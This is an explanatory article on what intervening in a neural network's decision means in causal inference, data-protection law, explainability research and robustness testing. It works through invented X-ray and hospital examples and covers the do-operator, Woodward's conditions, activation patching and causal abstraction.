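# What "human intervention" in a neural network's decision means in causal inference, data-protection law, explainability and robustness testing

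## What does it mean for a human to intervene in a neural network's decision?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a diagnosis, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern the arithmetic. In the broadest sense, intervening in a network's decision means deliberately changing the input, a value inside the network, the output, or the process around it to alter or test the decision.

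Four fields define human intervention more narrowly. In causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, it means forcing a variable to take a value while leaving the rest of the system alone. Under data-protection law, it means involving a person who has the power to change the outcome. In explainability research, which looks for the reasons behind a network's answers, it includes correcting what the network has estimated about a case. In robustness testing, it means altering the input, for instance by blurring an image, and checking whether the answer stays the same. An engineer who overwrites one number inside a network may therefore have carried out a valid causal intervention even though no person has looked at the application the network rejected.

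### From input to decision

A neural network is made of artificial neurons. According to *Inferential Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2025), the slides of a tutorial on trained networks in use, a neuron has several inputs, a weight for each input, an extra number called the bias, an activation function and a single output. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the sum through the activation function, which might, for example, replace every negative number with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. Layer 0 holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each hidden layer, from 1 to K − 1, takes the results of the previous layer, and layer K produces the output. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its activations.

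A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer, layer K, outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. Prabhushankar and AlRegib write the logits as ŷ = f(x), where x is the input and f is the trained network. The decision, or predicted class, is the class with the largest logit, argmax ŷ. A further function converts the logits into probabilities. In their illustration, a network with four animal classes gives one class 89 per cent and another 9. For an unfamiliar, noisy picture, the two figures are 53 and 39. The argmax returns the leading class in both cases, so someone who sees only the decision cannot tell whether the margin was large or small.

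When the question has only two answers, a single probability is enough, and the decision depends on whether it is above or below a threshold. Training does not set this threshold, so the organisation that uses the network chooses it, ideally by considering how serious each kind of mistake would be.

An invented case makes the steps concrete. A network takes a chest X-ray and estimates two findings on a scale from 0 to 1: fluid in the lung, 0.9, and an enlarged heart, 0.2. From those two numbers alone it computes the probability of heart failure:

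probability = sigmoid(−2 + 3 × fluid + 1.5 × heart)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Here z = −2 + 2.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the probability is 0.73. An insurer's system refuses cover to anybody above 0.5, so it refuses this applicant, who has no fluid in the lung and no heart failure. The error is in one activation, the 0.9, and the arithmetic after it is correct. The network and insurer are fictitious, and the weights don't come from medical data. The example is also simpler than most real networks, which have a great many activations, few of them with labels a doctor would recognise.

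### Where a person can act

Someone who wants to do something about the refusal, or to find out how it came about, has five places to act:

- The input. A radiographer can take a second X-ray; a tester can blur the first one or cover part of it with a grey patch. The network then runs as before on different pixels, and nobody knows beforehand what the two estimates will be.
- An activation. A physician who has examined the applicant can overwrite the fluid estimate with 0. The formula now gives sigmoid(−1.7) = 0.15, and the insurer's system grants cover. This is easy where the network has a slot for "fluid"; *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a method for making such corrections in trained networks that have no slots of that kind by design.
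- The output. An underwriter can leave the 0.73 as it is and grant cover anyway. No number inside the network changes.
- The trained weights. An engineer can cut the weight on fluid from 3 to 1, which brings this applicant down to 0.31.
- The organisation's procedure around the model. The insurer can raise the threshold to 0.8, send every refusal to a physician, or stop using the network.

Any of the five interventions can end with cover for this applicant, but they differ in what else they change. Overwriting the activation removes the false estimate and lets the rest of the computation follow from the true one. The underwriter's override leaves the false estimate on file, so the same scan will lead to the same refusal next year unless somebody intervenes again. A new weight or threshold also affects people who never complained. For example, the original formula also gives 0.73 to a second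 applicant who certainly has fluid in the lung (1.0) and has a normal heart (0). The smaller weight lowers that score to 0.27, and with the threshold at 0.8, a score of 0.73 no longer leads to refusal. Either change would therefore also cover someone whose scan does show a warning sign.

Not every intervention changes the decision. If the physician corrects the wrong finding, setting the heart estimate to 0 but leaving the fluid estimate at 0.9, the probability drops only to 0.67 and the refusal stands.

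### One definition for several fields

Ghassan AlRegib and Mohit Prabhushankar, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, have tried to cover all these fields with one phrase. Their tutorial slides *Robust Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2023) describe intervenability, a word from privacy engineering, as "the amenability of neural network decisions to human interventions". They repeat the phrase in their 2024 and 2025 slides. The task varies by field. In causality it is to *assess* the amenability, in privacy to *assure* it, in explainability to *interpret* it, and in benchmarking to *verify* it.

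The slides explain each verb with little more than a quotation, but the X-ray case suggests what each could mean. For a causal analyst, assessing means overwriting the fluid estimate and recording that the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.15. Assuring means guaranteeing that people can interfere with the processing of their data, which is roughly the definition the slides take from the privacy researcher Marit Hansen. That guarantee depends on the insurer's staff and procedures, and no choice of network weights can provide it. Interpreting would mean showing the physician that the fluid estimate drives the refusal, so that there is something to correct. Verifying would mean running the network on many altered X-rays and counting how often its answer stays the same.

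The phrase describes what the fields share reasonably well, but the word "amenability" makes it hard to use as a definition for checking a system. The 2025 slides include a case study of what Prabhushankar and AlRegib call negative interventions. One is the adversarial attack, in which someone adds noise too faint for a person to see so that the network misclassifies an image. Another is membership inference, in which an attacker trains a second classifier on the network's outputs to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training data. A network that changes its answer in response to adversarial noise is highly amenable to human intervention, but robustness researchers work to prevent such changes. The physician with the corrected fluid estimate, however, wants the answer to change. The phrase doesn't specify when more amenability is better. It also doesn't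 specify whether the network or the organization using it must be amenable, since an insurer could reverse refusals on request even if its network allowed no change.

One of the quotations has the wrong source. The slides credit the sentence for causality, "Interventions in data are manipulations that are designed to test for causal factors", to Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. That article has no such sentence. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, wrote it themselves and cited a 2009 overview of causal inference by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They cite Schölkopf and colleagues only in the sentence after it, on a different point, which may be how the credit slipped. (The quotations for explainability, benchmarking and prompting do appear where the slides place them.)

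The misattribution matters because the two accounts differ slightly. The misattributed sentence defines an intervention by its purpose, which is to test for causes. Schölkopf and colleagues define it, regardless of purpose, as a change to one or more of the equations in a causal model that describe how each variable arises from its causes. They also write of the "separate intervenability of causal variables", which is a property of the variables and doesn't involve a human.

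### Prompting

The outlines of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 slides list prompting as a fifth field, although the 2023 and 2024 summaries cover only the other four. In 2025 Prabhushankar and AlRegib describe it with the verb *actuate*, which suggests that the prompt sets the model going. The quotation beside it, from *PointPrompt* (Quesada, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2024), is a warning that a model's response to a prompt can be unpredictable, not a definition of intervention.

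The study behind the quotation examined how people prompt the Segment Anything Model, which Meta released in 2023. The model traces the outline of an object in an image, and a user guides it by clicking on points inside the object (inclusion points) and outside it (exclusion points). Quesada and colleagues gave 16 sets of images, 6,000 images in all, to separate groups of three or four people. After each prompt, participants saw the model's outline next to the true one, with a score for the overlap. The researchers asked them to get the score as high as possible. On average, participants prompted about twice as much as they needed to, and extra points often made the outline worse. In one image, adding a single click on a dolphin's tail changed the outline markedly. The 2025 slides therefore list this kind of trial and error, along with the attacks, as a negative intervention.

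Whether a prompt counts as an intervention depends on when the user gives it. The tool in this study showed no outline until the user had placed at least one point of each kind, so those first clicks request an outline and have no earlier decision to alter. Every later click changes an existing outline, which fits the broad sense of intervention well enough. In the terms of the X-ray case, it is an action on the input.

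Others have extended the vocabulary of intervention further. *Inferential Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar, AlRegib and Wang, 2025), a version of the tutorial for a different conference, adds a part on fairness interventions. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) applies the vocabulary to the design of workplace AI.

### Who acts, on what, when, and with what result

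The definitions differ more sharply on four questions than in the verbs they use. One is who acts. Data-protection law requires a human, and it matters a great deal which one, because an employee who can only pass on the network's refusal has no power over the outcome. In a robustness benchmark, a script makes the changes, and people are no longer involved once they have written it. Causal inference does not require a person at all. Schölkopf and colleagues note that interventions need not be deliberate, and that a drift in people's tastes can change the statistics in the same way.

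The fields also differ over what the person acts on. Robustness benchmarks change pixels, while explainability research focuses on the 0.9, the estimate that a physician can understand and dispute. Data-protection law covers the refusal and the processing of personal data that led to it. A causal analyst can intervene on any variable, as long as there is a model of how it depends on the others.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar write about intervenability "at inference", which for them covers both testing a finished network and deploying it. The abstract of *Robustness at Inference*, a related tutorial at the computer-vision conference CVPR, also calls for networks that humans can intervene on at the decision-making stage. This timing excludes retraining. It also fits poorly with the case of the insurer's applicant, who first hears of the decision after it has been made.

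The fields disagree most about what counts as success. Prabhushankar and AlRegib propose that the goal of human interventions at inference is to reduce uncertainty. This goal suits some purposes but not the applicant's, because a sharper X-ray that moved the fluid estimate from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the probability to 0.78 and leave the network more confident in a false result. A causal analyst succeeds by measuring the effect of a change correctly, even if the effect is zero. For the physician, success is a corrected estimate and a decision that follows from it, and for the applicant it is a review by somebody able to grant cover. The benchmark's designer hopes a right answer will stay the same under blur or noise. Even within a single field, it can be unclear which intervention to choose. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2024), in *Robust Neural Networks*, compared three ways of masking an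 image to judge an explanation, found that each favoured a different kind of explanation, and concluded that choosing the right intervention "is still an art".

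## What counts as an intervention in causal inference?

In causal inference, forcing a variable to a value means replacing the one rule in a causal model that normally determines that variable. Judea Pearl developed the notation for this operation and much of its mathematics.

As an example, an invented hospital has two X-ray machines, a portable scanner that staff wheel to the bedside and a fixed one in the radiology department. Half the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Severely ill patients are hard to move, so 90 per cent of them get the portable scanner, compared with 10 per cent of the mildly ill. The disease the doctors are looking for is present in 80 per cent of severely ill patients and 20 per cent of mildly ill ones. Each machine prints its own marker in the corner of the image.

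A structural causal model describes this hospital with one equation for each variable. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, give the general form:

x_i := f_i(pa_i, ε_i)

Here pa_i stands for the parents of x_i, which are its direct causes within the model, and ε_i for the influences on x_i that the model leaves out. These ε terms are random and independent of one another. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program: the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and not the other way round. For the hospital, with each ε a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equations are:

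- severity := severe if ε₁ < 0.5, otherwise mild
- scanner := portable if ε₂ < 0.9 (for a severe patient) or ε₂ < 0.1 (for a mild one), otherwise fixed
- disease := present if ε₃ < 0.8 (for a severe patient) or ε₃ < 0.2 (for a mild one), otherwise absent
- marker := scanner

The equations can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each parent to its child. One branch is severity → scanner → marker, and the other is severity → disease. No arrow runs from scanner to disease because, in this hospital, scanning patients does not make them ill.

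### Observing a value and setting it

Of 1,000 patients, 500 get the portable scanner, of whom 450 are severe cases and 50 are mild. Of these, 360 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones have the disease, so P(disease | portable) = 370/500 = 0.74. For the fixed scanner, the probability is 0.26. Someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the portable scanner is dangerous.

The do-operator expresses the other question, what would happen if the hospital used the portable scanner for everybody. Writing do(scanner = portable) replaces the second equation with "scanner := portable" and leaves the equations for severity, disease and marker unchanged. All 1,000 patients now go through the portable machine. Of these, 400 severe and 100 mild patients have the disease, so P(disease | do(portable)) = 0.50. P(disease | do(fixed)) is also 0.50.

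The general rule is the truncated factorisation. Without any intervention, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor per variable, P(x_i | pa_i). An intervention that forces the variables in a set S to the values s removes their factors:

P(x₁, …, x_n | do(s)) = ∏ P(x_i | pa_i), taken over all i not in S

This holds for outcomes that agree with s; any other outcome has probability zero. For severity, scanner and disease, the ordinary product is P(severity) × P(scanner | severity) × P(disease | severity), and forcing the scanner strikes out the middle factor. Summing what remains over severity gives a case of the adjustment formula, in which z stands for a suitable set of variables, here the common cause of x and y:

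P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The corresponding formula for passive observation, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in its weights. Severe cases make up 90 per cent of patients on the portable scanner, so the observational probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. They make up half of patients across the hospital, so the interventional probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

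This calculation works because the hospital recorded severity. Kaddour and colleagues call a causal quantity identifiable if it can be computed from statistical quantities alone. A known causal graph with no hidden common causes is enough to make it identifiable. If the records held only scanner and disease, adding more records would not make the calculation possible.

The hospital also can't tell from its records which way the arrows point. Suppose the disease makes people severely ill, so that the graph runs disease → severity → scanner. If half of all patients have the disease, and 80 per cent of those with it and 20 per cent of those without it are severely ill, every table the hospital could draw up would look the same as before. The answer about the scanner is still 0.50. But forcing every patient's severity to "mild" would cut the disease rate to 20 per cent under the first model and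 leave it at 50 per cent under the second. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a garden sprinkler example, in which a graph with arrows running from the slippery pavement back to the rain also fits the data.

The do-operator describes what happens to a population. A patient who asks "would I have had the disease if I had been only mildly ill?" is asking for a counterfactual, which takes three steps. The analyst works out what the observed facts imply about the ε terms, replaces the equation for severity, and computes the result. If a severe patient has the disease, ε₃ must be below 0.8. The same patient would have had the disease in a mild case only if ε₃ were below 0.2, and the probability of that, given that ε₃ is below 0.8, is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For a patient about whom nothing is known, the probability of disease under do(severity = mild) is 0.20. People who contest a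 decision about themselves are usually asking the counterfactual question.

### Hard and soft interventions

A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. One way to do this is to fix the variable at a single value. Another is to choose each patient's scanner by coin toss, so that severity has no influence on the choice. The disease rate among patients assigned to the portable scanner is then 0.50, the same as under do(portable), which is why randomised trials can measure causal effects.

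A soft intervention changes the mechanism without removing it. Suppose the hospital buys better trolleys, and the share of severe patients who get portable scans falls from 90 to 60 per cent, while nothing changes for mild patients. Severity still affects the choice of scanner, but less than before. The disease rate is now 0.71 among portable scans and 0.38 among fixed ones, so the gap has shrunk from 0.48 to 0.33, even though the number of ill people is the same.

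Some researchers use "soft" more narrowly, to mean adding an independent source of variation to the existing causes. The philosopher James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an experiment in which people receive random amounts of extra income, while their wages and savings still count towards the total.

### Intervening in the world and on a model's input

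The example now includes a neural network trained on the hospital's old records to estimate the probability of disease from the picture. The marker is easy to detect and predicts the disease fairly well, and this network uses nothing else. It outputs 0.74 for a portable marker and 0.26 for a fixed one, which are the best possible estimates from the marker alone. The model of the hospital gains a fifth equation, in which the marker is the only parent of the output.

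Somebody who opens a stored picture and swaps one marker for the other moves the output by 0.48 and changes nobody's health. This is a perfectly good causal intervention, and 0.48 is the correct size of the marker's effect on the output. The mistake would be to take it for an effect on the disease. Applying different interventions to the equations gives:

| Intervention | Average output of the network | Share of patients with the disease |
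|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| do(marker = portable), by editing the pictures | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| do(marker = fixed), by editing the pictures | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| do(scanner = portable), by wheeling it to every bed | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| do(severity = mild), before staff choose a scanner | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Using the portable scanner for everybody is an intervention in the world, but it helps the patients no more than editing the files does. Reducing everybody's illness to mild does help them. It also lowers the average output, but only because staff then choose the fixed scanner more often. Changing a patient's severity after the scan would not change the output for that image.

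Real networks take shortcuts of this sort. Kaddour and colleagues describe work by Singla and others on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which pictures of birds tend to include trees and branches. Classifiers trained on it learned to rely on such backgrounds and were more likely to misclassify the same object in a different setting. Pasting a bird onto a new background therefore reveals something about the classifier, not about birds. Robustness benchmarks also intervene on the input.

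### Woodward's conditions

Replacing an equation on paper is easy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives four conditions that a real event or action I must meet to count as an intervention on a variable X with respect to a possible effect Y. In the hospital example, X is the scanner, Y is the disease, and I might be a new rota that assigns patients to machines.

1. I alone determines X. The rota fails if nurses ignore it for the sickest patients.
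2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they expect to. The rota breaks it if patients on the portable scanner also avoid a crowded waiting room where they might catch the disease.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The rota fails if managers sent the portable scanner to one ward because of an outbreak there.
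4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. The rota fails if its introduction also changes which antibiotics patients receive.

Whether something is an intervention thus depends on the effect being studied. The rota that keeps patients out of the waiting room can be an intervention on the scanner with respect to the marker on the picture, since the waiting room doesn't affect what the machine prints, but it isn't one with respect to the disease.

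Woodward defines an intervention relative to a particular Y to avoid circularity. Pearl's version requires every other mechanism to stay intact, including any that leads from X to Y, which is awkward if the purpose of intervening is to find out whether such a mechanism exists. Woodward's conditions concern only the connections of I and Y other than any from X to Y. They still use the word "cause", so they cannot explain causation to someone who has no concept of it, and he doesn't intend them to.

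None of the four conditions mentions a person. Earlier philosophers had defined causation in terms of human action. In 1993, for example, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They then had to explain how friction between continental plates could have caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, given that nobody can move a plate. Woodward's account avoids this problem. If the fixed scanner breaks down for a fortnight and every patient goes to the portable one, the breakdown can count as an intervention, just as an order from management can. Scientists call this a natural experiment.

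Conversely, a deliberate human choice may not be an intervention. A doctor who examines each patient and then picks the scanner acts freely and sensibly, but the severity of the patient's illness influences both the choice of scanner and the disease, so the third condition fails. Much of what people hope for from a human reviewer is attention to the individual case, which is a source of bias in an experiment.

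### Must a cause be manipulable?

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland proposed a stronger requirement, "no causation without manipulation". Holland, the statistician Donald Rubin and the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman hold that a causal claim is defective or unclear if nobody could manipulate the supposed cause even in principle. Their examples include race and gender, because it is hard to say what changing them would involve. Other variables are a problem because they can be changed in too many ways. A person can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, and these may affect lifespan differently, so "the effect of obesity" may not be one quantity.

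Pearl rejects the restriction because in his framework do(X = x) is an operation on equations and requires no method for carrying it out. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, and an analyst can use Newton's equations to set the moon's pull to another value and calculate the result without explaining how to move the moon.

This answer lets in too much. An equation can make an animal's kind, kitten or lizard, determine whether its blood is warm. Setting the kind to "kitten" then yields warm blood, so being a kitten counts as a cause. Some philosophers accept that. Woodward leans towards a middle position, on which an intervention is possible if well-founded theory lets us describe it coherently and calculate what would follow. Moving the moon qualifies, even if every physical means of moving it would also disturb the tides directly. Turning a raven into a lizard doesn't, and "being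 a raven causes blackness" should be replaced by a claim about the genes for pigment. Pearl himself doesn't always take the permissive view. He has written that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe because nothing remains outside it to do the manipulating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this remark presupposes more than the free setting of values.

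This dispute mostly doesn't arise for a network's inputs. If an insurer's form has a box for the applicant's sex, changing the entry is a well-defined act, but it isn't the same as changing the applicant's sex and nothing else, which is the contested idea. A network whose output stays the same when the entry changes may still depend on sex through other entries, such as occupation.

### Which actions count as which interventions?

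*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) presents a mathematical version of the difficulty over obesity. It argues that a causal model makes no testable predictions about interventions until someone specifies which real actions correspond to which interventions in the model.

In one dialogue, Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will go on varying as before. Omar does something that makes B always 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries a different action, after which B is always 5 and A varies as before, and Sofia considers her model confirmed. But she would accept an action as an intervention on B alone only if A kept varying as before, so nothing Omar did could have proved her wrong. Her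 prediction would have been just as safe if B actually caused A.

Jørgensen and colleagues then prove that the problem is general. Suppose an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the results that the model predicts for that intervention. Every model that fits the passive observations then survives every experiment, whichever way its arrows point. This circular rule is also hard to avoid, because it follows (for any action that changes the observed distribution) from four requirements that all look reasonable:

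- an action that produces the results of an intervention counts as that intervention;
- no action counts as two interventions with different predicted results;
- whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions the model covers;
- an action that creates dependencies the graph doesn't allow counts as no intervention at all.

At least one of them must be dropped. One option is to allow only hard interventions, so that an action that only alters a mechanism can't excuse a failed prediction. Another is to reject the excuse that an action changed several variables at once. A third is to count only the simplest action that achieves the result, which requires an independent measure of simplicity.

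In their deliberately simplified cholesterol example, a score for heart disease averages 2 × LDL − HDL, where LDL and HDL are two types of cholesterol. A researcher who measures only the total, LDL + HDL, finds that the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the total, and proposes that total cholesterol causes heart disease. An action that adds one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, while one that adds one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Under either of the first two options, the LDL result refutes the researcher's model, but under the circular rule the researcher can keep the model by replying that the action must have affected heart disease directly.

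This is less of a problem for ordinary experiments than it may seem. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that protocols and scientific conventions often restrict what counts as an intervention, even if nobody writes the restriction down. The hospital could specify in advance that do(scanner = portable) means assigning patients to the portable scanner by a rota based on date of admission, with the same waiting room and drugs for everybody. An unexpected disease rate would then count against its model. Woodward's conditions help in writing such a protocol, but checking them requires causal knowledge about the rota.

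The argument is stronger where no such conventions exist. Developers who want to make a language model more honest can train it on people's ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that people have no shared intuition about whether these are two ways of making the same intervention, or about which of the model's other traits may change in the process.

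### What the definition requires of a system

Intervening on a neural network in this sense requires first choosing the variables. A single pixel is a variable, but few people have causal questions about one. "Marker" is a function of many pixels, and "severity" may not correspond to anything in the picture. The choice matters because a summary variable, such as total cholesterol, may have no single effect to measure.

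An intervention also requires that one mechanism can be changed without disturbing the rest, which Kaddour and colleagues call the principle of independent mechanisms. If the portable scanner prints a different marker and also takes grainier pictures, switching scanners changes both, but editing the file can change the marker alone. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has argued that the mechanisms in real systems generally can't be changed separately.

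Finally, someone has to know which variable an action changes. With patients and hospitals, this takes a protocol and some trust. Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for a neural network's activations, because the network's connections supply the causal structure and there is little doubt about what overwriting an activation does to the computation.

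## When is a change inside a neural network a causal intervention?

A trained network already has the form of a structural causal model, because each layer's formula is an equation that produces that layer's activations from those of the layer before. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a network with two hidden layers as

H₁ := f₁(X), H₂ := f₂(H₁), Y := f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of the hidden layers and Y is the output. The equations have no ε terms, since nothing inside the network is random: the same input and the same intervention always give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly.

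Overwriting an activation is therefore a causal intervention almost by definition. It is much less clear which concept, if any, the intervention sets.

### Zeroing, patching and swapping

In the invented X-ray network, the score before the sigmoid is −2 + 3 × fluid + 1.5 × heart. For the refused applicant (fluid 0.9, heart 0.2), this score is 1.

The simplest experiment is to set a unit to zero, which researchers call ablation. Replacing the equation for fluid with "fluid := 0" is a hard intervention, and it lowers the score to −1.7. Replacing it with an equation that halves the usual value would be a soft intervention.

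Activation patching copies an activation from one input's run into another's. Suppose a grey patch over part of the applicant's scan brings the estimates down to 0.2 for fluid and 0 for heart, so that the score is −1.4. An engineer runs the network on the clean scan and stores the fluid value, 0.9. Then the engineer runs it on the covered scan and overwrites 0.2 with 0.9, which gives a score of 0.7. Asiaee expresses the result as the share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovers, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

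recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

For fluid this is (0.7 + 1.4) / (1 + 1.4) = 0.875, and for heart it is 0.125. The two shares add up to 1 only because the last step is a plain sum. In a real network the components interact, so the shares need not add up to any fixed total.

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar operation, the interchange intervention, to test a hypothesis about how a network computes its output. In the paper's example, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then S + z, and that the activations at some location L hold S.

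The researcher first runs the algorithm, which returns 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3). If S is given its value from a source input, (4, 5, 6), the algorithm returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the source input and stores the activations at L, then runs it on the base input, replacing the activations at L with the stored ones. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would mean that L made no difference, and an output of 15 would mean that L also carried z.

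If the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler causal model that responds to interventions as the network does. The usual measure of agreement is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues includes a toy network, with weights set by hand, that is small enough to check every case. The network takes four shapes, each one of three kinds, and decides whether the two pairs match in the same way (both equal or both unequal). There are 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps from one source and 531,441 from two, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

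Trained networks do not always match an algorithm exactly. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues tested two models trained on a difficult set of logical inferences. One, based on the language model BERT, got 88 per cent of the test items right and partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the labels. A simpler model, which got 46 per cent right, showed none of the algorithm's structure.

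### From a number to a concept

Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for activations, but it covers only their numerical values. The claim that setting a unit to 0 also sets "fluid" to "absent" is a hypothesis about what the unit represents.

A concept can be readable from an activation even when the network does not use it to produce the output. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read such concepts. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe succeeds, but editing the activation it reads would not change the output.

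A further difficulty is that a concept rarely has a unit to itself. Suppose the adding network stores its two intermediate quantities, S and z, in two units as follows:

h₁ = S + 2z, h₂ = 2S − z, output = (3h₁ + h₂) / 5

The base input gives (h₁, h₂) = (9, 3) and an output of 6. The source input gives (21, 12) and an output of 15. Copying only h₁ from source to base produces 13.2, and copying only h₂ produces 7.8. Neither matches the algorithm's prediction of 12, although the network does compute S. An experimenter can instead change coordinates to S = (h₁ + 2h₂) / 5 and z = (2h₁ − h₂) / 5, swap only S, and convert back. The units become (15, 15) and the output is 12.

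Ordinary hard and soft interventions can't express this step because they replace a unit's entire equation, and each unit here encodes both S and z. Geiger and colleagues define a broader operation, the interventional, which takes the old equations and returns modified ones. It can change the part of each unit that encodes S and keep the part that encodes z.

In a real network, nobody knows the right coordinates beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains a rotation of its activations until swaps along the new axes have the predicted effects. The method found perfect alignments for equality between objects and entailment between words. However, the entailment variable broke down into representations of the individual words,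 so the perfect alignment did not show that the network represented entailment as a single variable. The original method required a manual search for the number of dimensions a concept takes up. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number during training, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

### States the network never reaches

In the adding network, swapping S produces the same state as the input (4, 5, 3). Copying h₁ alone produces the state (21, 3), which corresponds to x + y = 5.4 and z = 7.8, so no whole-number input could produce it. The network's behavior in such a state may have little to do with how it normally works.

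*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits usually produce states outside the network's natural range. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the right-hand edge with the second coordinate of a state at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. If researchers try enough pairs, some combination will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on real networks: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks them into features), and the search method used on Alpaca. With all three, the edited states were further from the natural states than natural states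 are from each other. Some published experiments make more extreme edits, multiplying a feature by as much as 15.

Adding a direction to a network's internal state can change its output through a unit that natural inputs never activate, which can mislead researchers about whether that direction normally determines the class. Suppose a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B by adding the outputs of three units, and outputs A if the total is above zero. Each unit outputs zero unless its own sum is positive, and the third outputs zero for every natural input. A researcher adds the average difference between A and B to a state from class B, and the network outputs A. In one of the two class-B cases, however, the whole total comes from the third unit.

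An edit can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra number that depends on context. An unedited state never gives C while this number is below 1, but the edited state gives A only below 0.75 and gives C above that. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would not notice the damage.

Not every departure matters. If the next layer's weights cancel the change in activations, that layer's output stays exactly the same. Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made, since it may not affect a claim about the whole computation but still invalidate one about a single unit inside it.

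As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the coordinate change with an added penalty, which pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the same concept values. On an artificial task with ten classes, using the penalty in place of the usual training goal cut the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange intervention accuracy rose slightly, from 0.997 to 0.999. When they fitted a mapping on one group of classes and tested it on another, smaller distances in training went with higher accuracy on the new group, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in that accuracy. These results come from small synthetic networks. On Alpaca, they showed only that a light penalty reduces the distance without loss of accuracy.

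### Mappings that fit too well

The change of coordinates is a trained model, and if it is flexible enough, it can create the structure it was meant to find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. An unrestricted function can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would return, and set the activations to a state that produces that answer.

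The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. The experiments suggest that learning it is quite feasible. In the task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothetical algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. With a non-linear mapping, accuracy on test swaps reached 100 per cent in untrained language models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to that only in the fully trained model.

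Even without flexible mappings, two rival accounts can both pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every set of units. Two incompatible algorithms each scored a perfect 1 at several locations.

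The natural response is to allow only linear mappings. This is a reasonable working assumption about how language models work, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks have been trained to do so. Sutter and colleagues interpret the evidence differently and think some concepts are non-linear.

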